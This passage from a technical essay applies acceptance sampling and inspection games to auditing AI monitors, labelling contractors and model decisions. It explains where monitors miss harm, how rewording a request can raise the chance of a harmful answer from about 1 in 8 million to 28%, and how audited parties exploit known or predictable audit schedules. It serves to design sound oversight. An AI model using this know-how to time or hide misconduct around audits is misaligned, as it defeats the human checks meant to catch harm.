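Planted cases, like any seeded items, may not resemble real ones. The statistical range of 82% to 95% does not include this uncertainty, which may be much larger. If the test's designers can't imagine a certain kind of harmful action, they won't plant it, and they probably haven't built the monitor to recognise it. The random sample of unflagged actions can include real misses of any kind, but it contains too few of them. An organisation that uses both methods can at least check whether the misses in its random sample resemble the cases it planted.

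### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Some failures are so rare that a sample of practical size is unlikely to contain them. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the estimates for this oversampling. Other researchers have tried to estimate the probability of such failures from less extreme results.

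Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a language model's answers vary. A request that the model refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. Each request therefore has its own probability, p, of producing the harmful behaviour, and most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest p. The method has four steps:

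1. Estimate p for each of, say, 1,000 test requests.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts roughly a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in 100,000 to forecast the worst request among 100,000.

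Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the misuse tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the results.

An estimate that may be off by a factor of ten is good enough for a warning but too rough for an accept-or-reject rule, since the error could turn a clear pass into a clear failure. In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because running the model repeatedly would have taken too much compute. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests, but people trying to misuse a model adapt their requests to it, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge.

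Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the probabilities themselves cheaper to estimate. They alter a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They collect answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to give it:

estimated probability = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

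Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is its probability under the original model, and q(x) is its probability under the unsafe model. If the unsafe model gives a harmful answer 10,000 times as often as the original, that answer counts as 1/10,000. This is the same correction as in skewed sampling, and it likewise requires the unsafe model to have some chance of giving every answer the original could give.

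The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 clean answers from the original model would rule out only rates above 0.6%. Some of the paper's estimates are far smaller, down to 5 in a trillion. Those are hard to trust because the comparison samples had only 10,000 answers per request, too few to confirm anything so rare.

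The experiments also show that a model can pass a single test and still give a harmful answer when asked again. One Llama model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Small changes in wording also mattered. The model had an estimated 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for "the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes", but a 28% chance when asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". An auditor who tests only one wording of each request can therefore be wrong by a factor of millions about the chance of a harmful answer when the next user words it differently.

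The unsafe version requires access to the model's weights, which customers of commercial models don't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged method that uses only the model's answers. It draws random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, and searches for similar prompts with responses at least as severe. It then repeats this at a higher level of severity. Suppose each of two stages keeps the worst 10% of prompts, and 20% of the prompts in the final group produce responses that exceed the limit. The estimated probability of exceeding the limit is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. As few as 200 responses were enough to estimate the probability of extremely long answers.

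This works because an answer can be slightly too long before it is much too long, so each stage can build on the last. Deleting a backup has no intermediate levels unless the auditor can define near misses, such as an agent looking up the delete command without running it. The random prompts also come from a mathematical formula, not from real users. Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities can be used to compare models under the same conditions but do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in actual use.

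All three methods estimate how often a model misbehaves, not how often a monitor misses it. They also depend on a judge or a simple rule to identify the behaviour. An organisation could use them to decide which agents need closer monitoring, but would still have to test the monitor separately.

### Combining flags with ordinary review

The American food benefit programme SNAP provides a worked case of what to do with cases that an AI system doesn't flag. From October 2027, states where payment errors amount to 6% or more of benefits will have to pay part of the cost of those benefits, which could exceed a billion dollars a year in some states. Many are considering a second review of cases before payment. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated three ways of doing this with real records of past errors:

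- Reviewers check the cases that a statistical model ranks as riskiest, without knowing where in the case an error might be.
- Reviewers check specific discrepancies that an AI system flags.
- Reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then give unflagged cases an ordinary review in order of risk.

Twenty-seven states and other jurisdictions started at 6% or more. The flags alone brought 19 of them below the limit, ordinary review brought 25, and the combination brought 26. Where both ordinary review and the combination succeeded, ordinary review typically cost about seven times as much as the combination.

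The flags were simulated too, and much of the cost advantage follows from the assumptions. A flag takes 5 minutes to check, 80% of flags are right, and reviewers correct 80% of the errors they are shown, so a reviewer checking flags corrects about 7.7 errors an hour. An ordinary check of one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time, so a reviewer corrects at most three parts an hour, even if every part contains errors. Chohlas-Wood varied these assumptions one at a time, and the combination remained cheaper in most places where both approaches worked. Nobody has yet shown that a real AI system can flag SNAP errors this reliably.

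The result for flags alone is more useful to someone auditing monitors. The simulated system can't flag errors that leave no trace in the case file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of flagged cases while the error rate was still above 6%. When the simulation allowed the system to recognise fewer kinds of error, flags alone succeeded in only 14 of the 27 places, but the combination still succeeded in 25 because people also reviewed unflagged cases.

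Even the combined review can't measure how many errors remain, since it favours risky cases. To measure that, state SNAP auditors draw a separate random sample of cases every month. They interview the households again and collect new information, so they have a chance of discovering the unmentioned job. An auditor who samples an agent's unflagged actions needs similar outside evidence, such as server logs, the current state of the files or complaints from customers. If the auditor reads only the transcript that the monitor read, both will miss any harm that left no trace in it.

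## Errors that cluster and processes that change

Errors often come in groups. A contractor who misunderstands one guideline gets every label that depends on it wrong, and a model that misreads one kind of refund request will probably misread the next hundred like it. Whether grouped errors matter depends on how the checker draws the sample and what the auditor wants to conclude from it. Klie and colleagues treat them as a threat to acceptance sampling, which they say requires annotations to be "made independent and identically distributed", but this is a mistake for the plans they describe.

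### Judging a lot and judging a process

Suppose a lot of 1,000 labels contains 50 errors, all from one bad afternoon. If the checker draws 134 labels at random from the whole lot, the (134, 3) plan passes the lot 8% of the time, the same as if the errors were scattered. The hypergeometric formula uses the number of errors in the lot, not how they arose, so the worker's errors don't have to be random as long as the draw is.

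Klie and colleagues almost make this point. They recommend the hypergeometric formula and note that their sampling does not depend on the annotators' chance of making errors, because the inspection happens after the work is done. But in the same section, and again among the paper's limitations, they require independence, which a guarantee about a finished batch does not need.

It does matter for other claims. A *Type A* OC curve shows how likely one particular lot is to pass, given the share of errors in that lot. A *Type B* curve shows how likely lots from a process are to pass, given the probability p that the process gets an item wrong. *Acceptance Sampling*, a chapter of the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, explains that the binomial curve is correct in principle for lots from a statistically controlled process. In such a process, p stays the same and one item's result doesn't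 affect another's.

For large lots the two curves are nearly identical, so an auditor can easily use one to draw a conclusion that only the other supports. Suppose a model gets 1% of decisions wrong on average. The Type B curve for (132, 3) predicts that 96% of its weekly lots will pass. But suppose all the errors fall in one week out of five, when an influx of unfamiliar cases raises the error rate to 5%. The clean lots always pass and the bad ones pass 10% of the time, so only 82% pass overall. The plan still judges each lot with the stated risks, but the 96% forecast for the process is wrong. An auditor who saw four lots pass would also have no basis for accepting the fifth without checking it.

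The same limit applies within a week. A random sample of decisions from Monday to Thursday provides no evidence about Friday's decisions unless there is some reason to think Friday was similar.

### Drawing whole conversations or templates

The lot guarantee no longer holds when the checker draws items in groups. Someone who has read a long conversation to judge one of its 20 labels can judge the other 19 quickly, so checkers may be tempted to pick a few conversations and check every label in them. They may be tempted to do the same with *templates*, patterns that generate many nearly identical items, such as a form letter with different names.

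Suppose 20,000 labels come from 1,000 templates, 20 labels each, and 5% of the templates produce only wrong labels. A checker who picks seven templates at random and inspects all 140 of their labels has a 70% chance of finding no errors. If the checker instead picked 140 labels at random from the full set, that chance would be less than 0.1%.

Most clusters are less extreme. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how strongly errors group together. It is 0 if errors are no more alike within clusters than between them, and 1 if every cluster is either wholly right or wholly wrong. Its definition is

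ρ = σ² / (p(1 − p))

where p is the overall error rate and σ is the standard deviation of the clusters' own error rates. At an overall rate of 5%, a ρ of 0.2 means that clusters' rates vary with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

If the checker inspects m items from each cluster, the variance of the estimated error rate grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

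Dividing the sample size by D gives the *effective sample size*, the number of separately drawn items that would be equally informative (Hund, Bedrick and Pagano, 2015, *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys*). With 20 items per cluster and a ρ of 0.2, D is 4.8, so 132 items provide only as much information as about 28 drawn separately.

The full OC curve requires a model of how error rates vary between clusters. Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, use the *beta-binomial distribution*. It gives each cluster its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), and then treats errors within the cluster as independent. The probability of x errors among m items from one cluster is

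C(m, x) × B(x + a, m − x + b) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function, a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. Software combines the clusters and finds the chance that the total is no more than c. With three errors allowed in 140 labels and a ρ of 0.2, this gives the following results.

| True error rate | Chance of passing, 140 labels drawn separately | Chance of passing, 7 templates with 20 labels each |
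|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 86% |
| 2% | 69% | 71% |
| 3% | 39% | 56% |
| 5% | 8% | 32% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | 6% |

Clustering hurts both sides. Good lots fail almost three times as often, and lots with 5% errors pass four times as often.

Checking more labels from the same seven templates would barely help. However large m becomes, the effective sample size can't exceed 35, the number of clusters divided by ρ. By the corresponding rule in Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues, matching the protection of 132 separate labels requires at least 27 templates, even with unlimited labels from each. With 20 labels per template, it requires about 32 templates and 630 labels.

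Checking a few labels per cluster can still save time. Suppose it takes five minutes to read a conversation and one minute to judge each label in it. At a ρ of 0.2, getting the equivalent of 132 independent labels takes about 13 hours with one label per conversation, 8 hours with four, and 13 hours with 20.

Alternatively, an auditor can count each conversation as one item and mark it wrong if any of its labels is wrong. The hypergeometric formula then applies again, with n equal to the number of conversations. Klie and colleagues did this with sentences in their simulated audits of CoNLL 2003. Their advice to sample whole sentences is therefore sound, although they justify it with an unnecessary assumption about the annotators.

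### Clustered defects in factories

Makers of computer chips found early that defects clustered. This violated quality engineers' usual assumption that the number of defects per unit followed a Poisson distribution, which applies when defects occur independently at a constant rate. Albin and Friedman (1989), in *The Impact of Clustered Defect Distributions in IC Fabrication*, designed acceptance plans with a model that allowed for clustering and found that these plans differed dramatically from the Poisson plans.

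Defects on a production line may come in runs. Sampath Kumar (1983), in *Note on MIL-STD-1235 (ORD) Continuous Sampling Procedures for Markov-Dependent Processes*, cites a machine that made glass bottles from a single mould and produced good and bad ones in streaks. In such a *Markov-dependent* process, the chance that an item is defective depends on whether the previous one was. If 2% of items are defective and the correlation between neighbours is 0.46, the chance that the item after a defective one is also defective is about 47%.

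Sampath Kumar applied this model to Dodge's continuous plan, with an inspector who checks every item until 43 in a row are good and then checks every seventh. If items are independent, the average defect rate after inspection never exceeds 2.09%. At a correlation of 0.46, the limit rises to 2.49%. Defects that bunch together leave longer clean stretches between them, so the inspector returns to sampling sooner. When 5% of items are defective, the inspector needs about 86 checks on average to get 43 good items in a row at that correlation, compared with about 162 if items are independent.

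That is a fairly mild failure, about a fifth more defects than promised. Plans that must assess the process from consecutive items do worse. *Sequential and systematic sampling plans for the Markov-dependent production process* (2001) reports that they need large samples when the correlation is high. Spacing out the checks, for example by inspecting every tenth item, requires far fewer of them but a longer production run before the inspector can decide. An auditor of AI decisions can similarly check 100 decisions from one hour or 100 spread over the week. Spreading them out is nearly always better unless a quick answer is essential.

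### Clustered samples in health surveys

Public health workers adopted acceptance sampling in the 1980s under the name *lot quality assurance sampling*. The lot is a district, the items are households or children, and a "defect" might be a child who has missed a vaccination. Travel makes a simple random sample expensive, so survey teams often visit a few villages and check several households in each.

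Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues designed an audit of this type for human record-keeping. Community health workers in Rwanda visit 40 to 60 households each and write down, among other things, how many children under five live there. An auditor revisits some households and compares the answers with the register. The plan should pass areas where 5% of the records are wrong and fail those where 25% are, with a 10% risk of each mistake. If every household came from a different worker, 20 would be enough. With a ρ of 0.1, the plans include these:

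| Workers sampled | Households per worker | Total households |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 3 | 15 | 45 |
| 2 | 68 | 136 |

The last plan is impossible because no worker has 68 households. If ρ is 0.2, sampling two or three workers is not enough, however many households the auditor visits.

Auditors' main difficulty is having to guess ρ before they start. Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues tested a plan with four workers and nine households each, designed for a ρ of 0.1. When the true value was 0.2, the chance of passing a bad area rose from 9% to 14%. With nine workers and three households each, it rose only from 9% to 11%, so sampling more clusters also gives some protection against a wrong guess. Estimating ρ from the audit itself works badly with so few clusters. In the four-worker simulations, the average estimates were 0.04 to 0.07 when the true ρ was 0.1,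 and an auditor who relied on them would make the next sample too small.

The guess matters most when errors are rare, as they usually are in oversight work. Hund and colleagues compared three ways of designing plans to tell a 5% rate from a 10% rate. A plan without clustering needed 187 people, but with ten people per cluster the sample ranged from 320 to 550, depending mainly on whether the designer held ρ or σ constant as the overall rate changed. In data from vaccination surveys, both measures fell as coverage rose, so the data supported neither assumption. Hund and colleagues therefore advise using past estimates only from areas whose rates were near the plan's two limits. For the same reason, a correlation measured on a careless contractor's labels is a poor guide for a careful one.

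*Performance of small cluster surveys and the clustered LQAS design* reports that, in simulations based on survey data from Mali, clustered plans always identified the areas with clearly inadequate vaccination. All the misclassifications were on the cautious side and would have led to unnecessary vaccination. Areas between the two limits were harder to classify, as with any sampling plan.

Olives, Pagano and colleagues (2009), in *Cluster designs to assess the prevalence of acute malnutrition*, found that correlation between clusters raised the risk of passing a high-malnutrition area much more than correlation within clusters. They simulated surveys of 67 clusters with three children each, meant to distinguish 10% malnutrition from 5%. With no correlation, the chance of passing an area with 10% malnutrition was about 5%. A correlation of 0.05 within clusters raised it only to 6%, but when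 children in different clusters were correlated to the same degree, it rose to 39%.

Much of this apparent failure of sampling comes from the difference between Type A and Type B claims. Olives and colleagues counted errors against the underlying rate of 10%. If all the children in an area share a correlation of 0.05, the area's actual rate varies around 10% with a standard deviation of nearly 7 percentage points, so many of the simulated areas really did have little malnutrition. Passing them was often right for the area and wrong only as a judgement of the underlying rate. No sample from a single area, however large, could have corrected that misjudgement.

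### Models that repeat a mistake

Each contractor in a team of 20 has different misunderstandings, so their errors partly average out. When one model version labels everything, it can repeat the same misunderstanding on every similar item, and running more copies of the model adds no variety. The resulting clusters of errors may not match anything in the records. For example, a model might mishandle all requests that mention a particular currency when nobody has thought to sort requests by currency.

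Drawing items one by one from the whole lot protects against this without requiring the auditor to know what the clusters are. If the currency problem makes 5% of the week's labels wrong, a random sample of 132 will include about seven of them. But the verdict applies only to that week's mix of requests. If the requests that cause these errors double next month, so will the errors, even though the model hasn't changed.

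Sampling in clusters is especially tempting with agent runs, because a checker needs the context anyway. Sixty runs of 50 unflagged actions contain 3,000 actions. If 3,000 actions were drawn separately and all were clean, they would rule out a miss rate above 0.1%. But if misses occur in runs that are harmful from start to finish, 60 clean runs rule out only rates above 5%.

Clustering can also help the checker find more errors. Mood's theorem, under which the errors in a sample cannot be used to predict those in the uninspected items, assumes independent errors. With an overall error rate of 5% and a ρ of 0.2, finding one wrong label raises the chance that another from the same template is wrong from 5% to 24%, so it makes sense to check the rest of that template's labels and correct any errors. The auditor should leave these extra checks out of the count for the (132, 3) plan, because the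 checker chose those labels for being suspicious.

### An update in the middle of a lot

A midweek model update leaves the week's lot with work from two versions of the model. Suppose the invented organisation's 5,000 weekly decisions have a 1% error rate from Monday to Thursday, and an update on Thursday night raises it to 5%. The week's lot contains 90 errors, a rate of 1.8%, and passes the (132, 3) plan 79% of the time. Passing is a fair verdict on the week's decisions, but the version now in use has five times the error rate of the old one.

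If Friday's 1,000 decisions start a new lot, the plan (128, 3) will reject that lot about 90% of the time. The auditor has to check another 128 decisions, but gets a verdict on the version that will make next week's decisions. A change in the labelling guidelines, or in the instructions to people who use the model's advice, should also start a new lot, since either can shift the error rate suddenly. To divide lots this way, the organisation has to record which version and instructions produced each item.

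Vendors sometimes update a model without notice. One precaution is to have the model answer the same few hundred old cases every morning and compare the answers with earlier ones using software. A change larger than the usual day-to-day variation suggests an update, but it doesn't show whether the new answers are better or worse.

Another precaution is *stratified sampling*, in which the checker draws separately from each part of the lot. Minitab's *Data considerations for Attributes Acceptance Sampling* suggests this to make the sample representative. Taking 26 or 27 decisions from each day guarantees that Friday is in the sample and, for a large lot, keeps both of the plan's risks at or below the binomial figures. Friday's share is too small for a separate verdict on that day, however. If 5% of Friday's decisions are wrong, a checker who reviews 26 of them will find no errors 26% of the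 time.

The dates of the errors can still suggest that the error rate changed. Suppose a lot passes with three errors in its sample, all from Friday. With a constant error rate, three errors would fall on the same day only about 4% of the time. That is reason enough to check more of Friday's decisions before Monday.

### Measuring how much errors cluster

An auditor who checks several items from each of many clusters can compare the spread of the error counts with what chance would produce. Suppose the auditor inspects ten labels from each of 50 templates and finds 20 errors, a rate of 4%. Forty-three templates have no errors, four have one each, and the other three have two, five and nine.

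A first test is to shuffle the errors. When software scatters the 20 errors at random over the 500 labels, at least one template gets five or more errors in fewer than one in a thousand shuffles, so these errors clearly cluster.

To estimate how much, the auditor can use a formula from Hund and colleagues:

σ² = (m × s² − p(1 − p)) / (m − 1)

Here s² is the variance of the error rates observed in the templates, 0.0216 in this example. Using it directly would exaggerate the clustering, because observed rates based on ten labels vary by chance even if the true rates are equal. The formula removes this chance variation and gives a σ² of about 0.0198. Dividing by p(1 − p) gives a ρ of 0.51 and a design effect of 5.6, so the 500 labels provide about as much information as 89 independent ones.

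Checkers distort error counts when they miss errors or raise false alarms. *Two-stage lot quality assurance sampling framework for monitoring and evaluation*, a paper on surveys for tropical diseases, extends the beta-binomial model to account for an imperfect test. The same extension would allow for a checker's miss rate and false-alarm rate.

A wide spread has two possible causes, which call for different responses. Friedman and Albin (1991), in *Clustered defects in IC fabrication*, point out that standard control charts in chip factories often gave false alarms because defects there normally clustered, and engineers had to determine whether a process was really out of control. In the example, the template with nine errors may have a one-off cause that someone can fix, such as a garbled instruction. If similar templates turn up every month, clustering is normal for this work, and the auditor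 should draw labels separately or sample more templates.

A single acceptance sample can rarely show whether errors cluster, because a good lot yields only one or two errors in 132 checks. The auditor has to pool the results of several audits, all with the same model version and the same instructions. Otherwise, the effect of an update will look like clustering.

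## Workers and models that try to pass the audit

A contractor who guesses at difficult labels to save time makes errors by choice, and may also choose which items contain them. Arms inspectors faced this problem before AI auditors did. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) warned that a party with something to hide may tamper with the collection the inspector samples from.

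### Drawing the sample after the work is finished

Random selection still protects against clever placement of errors. The (132, 3) plan passes a large lot with a 5% error rate 10% of the time, wherever the contractor put the errors. This holds only if the contractor can't predict which labels the checker will draw and can't change them after the draw. The worker should therefore hand in the work first, and the organisation should store a copy that nobody can edit. Someone other than the worker should then draw the random numbers.

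Sampling in a fixed pattern, such as every 20th decision at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, may be good enough for catching accidental errors. It works poorly against a worker who is trying to pass the audit, because the worker can count items to predict which ones the checker will read. Sampling whole conversations is also riskier in this case, because a dishonest worker may confine the errors to a few of them.

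Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate what happens when the audited party knows the schedule. A company reports a figure about its system in each of 12 rounds, and the auditor checks some of the rounds. The benchmark tests five ways of distorting the reports against five audit policies. In one of the company's strategies, it reports honestly in the rounds it knows the auditor will check and overstates the figure by 5 percentage points in the others. The auditor then finds no discrepancy, even if the schedule was drawn at random, because the company has seen it. When the auditor keeps the random schedule private, it finds discrepancies. If a company overstated its figure in eight of the 12 rounds, four secret random checks would have a 1 in 495 chance of missing all eight.

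Another simulated company bases its report on fewer records when the figure is bad. The auditor allows for sampling noise, so its margin of tolerance is wider for reports based on fewer records. For a reported value of 40%, the margin is about 3 points with 1,000 records and nearly 10 points with 100, so an overstatement of 5 points exceeds the margin only in the larger report. One remedy in the benchmark flags any audited report based on fewer than 500 records. The company's strategies are hypothetical, and Burnat and Davidson do not estimate how often real firms use them.

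### How many checks it takes to find planted errors

An unpredictable sample can still miss a small number of planted errors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material, and it assumes an opponent who falsifies as few items as possible. Its planners decide how much missing material would matter and divide that by the amount in an average item. The result is the smallest number of items the opponent must falsify. The inspectors then need a sample large enough to include at least one falsified item.

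Suppose a lot of N items contains M planted errors and the checker inspects n items at random. Each planted error has a probability of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. If these chances were independent, all M errors would escape with probability (1 − n/N)^M. The true probability is slightly lower, because each error outside the sample leaves less room there for the others. Setting the expression equal to beta, the risk of missing all of them, and solving for n gives

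n = N × (1 − beta^(1/M)), approximately.

This is the formula used earlier for a monitor's rare misses. It errs towards too large a sample, but not by much. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact calculation saves at most three checks in any case that matters for nuclear safeguards. For a 95% chance of finding at least one planted error, the formula gives these samples:

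| Planted errors | Lot of 5,000 | Lot of 20,000 | Share of the lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,750 | 19,000 | 95% |
| 10 | 1,295 | 5,178 | 26% |
| 50 | 291 | 1,164 | 5.8% |
| 250 | 60 | 239 | 1.2% |

When a lot contains a fixed number of planted errors, the chance of catching one depends on the share of the lot that the checker inspects. The sample needed therefore grows in proportion to the lot, whereas the sample needed to detect a given error rate hardly depends on lot size. The rule "review 10%" suits accidental errors badly, but it makes some sense against planted ones, because it gives a 95% chance of catching at least one of 29 planted errors, however large the lot is.

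Spreading the planted errors over several lots doesn't help the opponent if the auditor samples the same share of each. If ten errors are divided among five lots and the auditor inspects 26% of each lot, the chance that all ten escape is still only 5%. The IAEA's manual shows that the same is true when groups of items contain different amounts of material and the inspectors use the formula for each group.

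*IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, uses the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies. Each holds 5.2 kg of uranium-235, and a loss of 75 kg would be significant. To take that much, an opponent would have to replace 15 assemblies with dummies. Inspectors who want a 50% chance of finding at least one dummy need to check five assemblies.

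An opponent could instead take a little from every item, which a rough test would not detect. If the 75 kg came evenly from 200 items of 5 kg, each would be only 7.5% short. One precise measurement of any item would still reveal the theft, so inspectors combine many rough tests with a few precise ones. An auditor of human decisions could likewise have the checker read most sampled cases quickly and a few very thoroughly.

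This reasoning works because small thefts have to add up to 75 kg. It also applies to a contractor who guesses labels to save time, since guessing ten labels saves almost no time and guessing hundreds is easy to detect. It does not apply to an agent that can do serious damage with a single action, because M is then 1 and sampling requires almost as much work as checking everything.

If honest workers get 1% of 5,000 decisions wrong by accident, a sample of 1,295 will contain about 13 of these mistakes, and a plan that allows no errors will reject nearly every honest lot. The plan is therefore usable only for errors that honest workers almost never make, such as approving a payment to an account that appears nowhere in the case file. The IAEA treats a single defect as "detection" but leaves the response open, so inspectors might, for example, let the plant correct its records before another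 inspection. A checker who misses half of the planted errors needs to inspect about 2,600 of the 5,000 decisions rather than 1,295.

### The audit rate that removes the gain from cheating

For low-enriched uranium, like that in the power plant, the IAEA accepts a 50% chance of detection. This may be enough to deter an opponent who is likely to lose more than they gain by cheating. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing in which the other side chooses whether to break the rules.

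Let g be what a worker gains by cheating undetected and b the penalty if the auditor detects it. The auditor checks a lot with probability p, and a check reveals cheating with probability d. A worker who cheats can expect to gain

(1 − pd) × g − pd × b

This is zero when

p = g / (d × (g + b))

and negative at any higher audit rate. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the equivalent condition for the overall chance of detection, which has to exceed g/(g + b).

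Suppose a contractor can save $500 on a lot by guessing the hard labels, which raises its error rate to 5%. If the lot is rejected, the contractor loses that $500 and another $2,000 in future work. The (132, 3) plan rejects such lots 90% of the time, so the auditor has to check 500/(0.9 × 2,500), or 22% of lots, to remove the incentive to guess. If the checker misses half of all errors, the plan rejects only 42% of such lots, and the auditor has to check 48% of all lots.

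| Penalty for a rejected lot | Audit rate needed, faultless checker | Audit rate needed, checker who misses half |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |
| $500 | 56% | No rate is enough |
| $2,000 | 22% | 48% |
| $10,000 | 5% | 11% |

In the top row, the organisation only asks the contractor to do a rejected lot properly, so a contractor who cheats loses nothing by being caught and sometimes gets away with it.

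Deterrence takes far fewer checks than inspecting every lot. With a $2,000 penalty, checking a random quarter of the lots is enough, which averages 33 labels per lot. But if a contractor misjudges the odds or doesn't care about them, three-quarters of the bad lots go into use unchecked.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish honest work too. The checker described earlier misses 30% of errors and marks 2% of correct labels as wrong. With that checker, the plan rejects 47% of lots with 1% errors and 93% of lots with 5% errors. If the auditor checks a quarter of all lots, an honest contractor loses $235 per lot on average, but one who guesses the hard labels loses only $81, so cheating becomes the better choice. To reverse this, the auditor has to check 36% of lots or have an expert confirm each recorded error.

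### Larger penalties and public commitments

The table suggests that a larger penalty lets the organisation audit less, but that doesn't mean there will be less cheating. Suppose the organisation doesn't commit to audits in advance and audits a given lot only when that seems worth the cost. An audit costs $264 (132 checks at $2 each) and has a 90% chance of catching a bad lot, which saves $3,000. If the contractor cheats on a share q of lots, an audit is worth the cost when 0.9 × $3,000 × q exceeds $264, or when q is above 9.8%.

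In equilibrium, the contractor cheats on 9.8% of lots and the organisation audits 22% of lots. If cheating were rarer, audits would not be worth their cost, so the organisation would stop auditing and the contractor would cheat more. Raising the penalty from $2,000 to $10,000 lowers the audit rate to 5%, but the contractor still cheats on 9.8% of lots because the penalty doesn't change what the organisation gains or loses by auditing.

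The result depends on who receives the penalty. Avenhaus analyses ticket inspections on Munich's public transport, where the inspectors' employer keeps the fines. In equilibrium, the share of passengers inspected is the fare divided by the fine, and the share who don't pay is the cost of an inspection divided by the fine. A larger fine therefore reduces both shares. An organisation that withholds pay for rejected lots is in a similar position but also has a motive to reject good work.

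Munich inspected passengers about as often as the formula recommends, but the fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time, so the checks were not truly random.

If the organisation announces in advance that it will check a random quarter of all lots, and the contractor believes it, the contractor stops cheating because it would lose money by continuing. The audits then cost the organisation $66 per lot. Without this commitment, cheating and audits together cost it about $293 per lot.

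The promised audit rate is difficult to maintain. Once the contractor is honest, every audit finds nothing and seems wasteful, so a manager short of money will want to cut audits. The contractor has to be able to see that the organisation keeps to its rate. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, imagines a roulette wheel or similar device whose odds the inspected party can verify. An organisation could write the rate into the contract and have an outside party randomly select the work to audit.

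Larger penalties help when the auditor commits to an audit rate in advance. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove this in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* for a model of benefit claims in which an agency announces how often it will audit each kind of claim. They assume that applicants settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency. Under that assumption, an auditor should set the rate slightly above the one that makes a worker indifferent between honesty and cheating, since an indifferent worker might cheat.

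Their method is to audit tempting claims more often. Suppose an applicant is entitled to $400 but could claim $700 or $1,000, and the penalty for a false claim is three times the payment. Auditing 14% of $700 claims and 20% of $1,000 claims reduces the expected value of either false claim to about $400, the value of an honest claim. In oversight work, the tempting verdict is often the one that takes the least effort. If a "safe" label needs no explanation and a "harmful" one needs a paragraph, the auditor should check more of the "safe" labels.

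Das and colleagues also find that the agency gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates after seeing the week's claims. This result assumes that each applicant is too small to affect the totals and that audits always expose a false claim. A contractor who supplies half of the week's labels violates the first assumption.

### Suppliers who wait for lighter inspection

A worker who deals with the same auditor every week can also learn when to cheat. In a game that Dresher introduced and von Stengel extends, an inspector has a limited number of visits and the other side can count them. Suppose an auditor has one audit for four weeks, and a worker would lose as much by getting caught as they would gain by cheating successfully once. The auditor does best by giving each of the first three weeks a 20% chance of being audited and the last week a 40% chance. The worker can still expect 60% of the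 gain from cheating successfully once, partly because nothing deters cheating after the audit.

Von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to such a schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. An auditor should therefore avoid a visible quota that can run out. If the auditor draws each week's audit independently, with the same probability, nobody can use this week's audit to predict next week's.

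A long stretch without audits can also weaken deterrence. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2026), Lukyanov models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector can carry out many audits. With each period that passes without an audit, the firm thinks it more likely that the inspector can't. Suppose a contractor thinks there is an 80% chance that the auditor checks 40% of lots and a 20% chance that a staff shortage limits the auditor to 5%. The contractor initially puts the chance of an audit at 33%. After four weeks without one, that estimate falls to about 19%, below the 22% needed for deterrence, even if the auditor is trying as hard as ever.

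In Lukyanov's model, an audit that finds nothing strengthens deterrence because it shows workers that the inspector can act. Organisations should therefore tell workers about completed audits, including clean ones, while keeping future selections secret. The result applies to particular sequences of past events and doesn't predict how often they will occur in real firms.

Switching rules reduce inspection after a run of good lots, so workers can know in advance when checks will be lighter. The reduced plan described earlier, with 50 checks and at most three errors allowed, rejects a lot with 5% errors only 24% of the time. If the auditor checks every lot under that plan, a $2,000 penalty is just enough to deter the contractor who saves $500 by guessing. A $1,000 penalty is too small under the reduced plan, though it would be more than enough under normal inspection.

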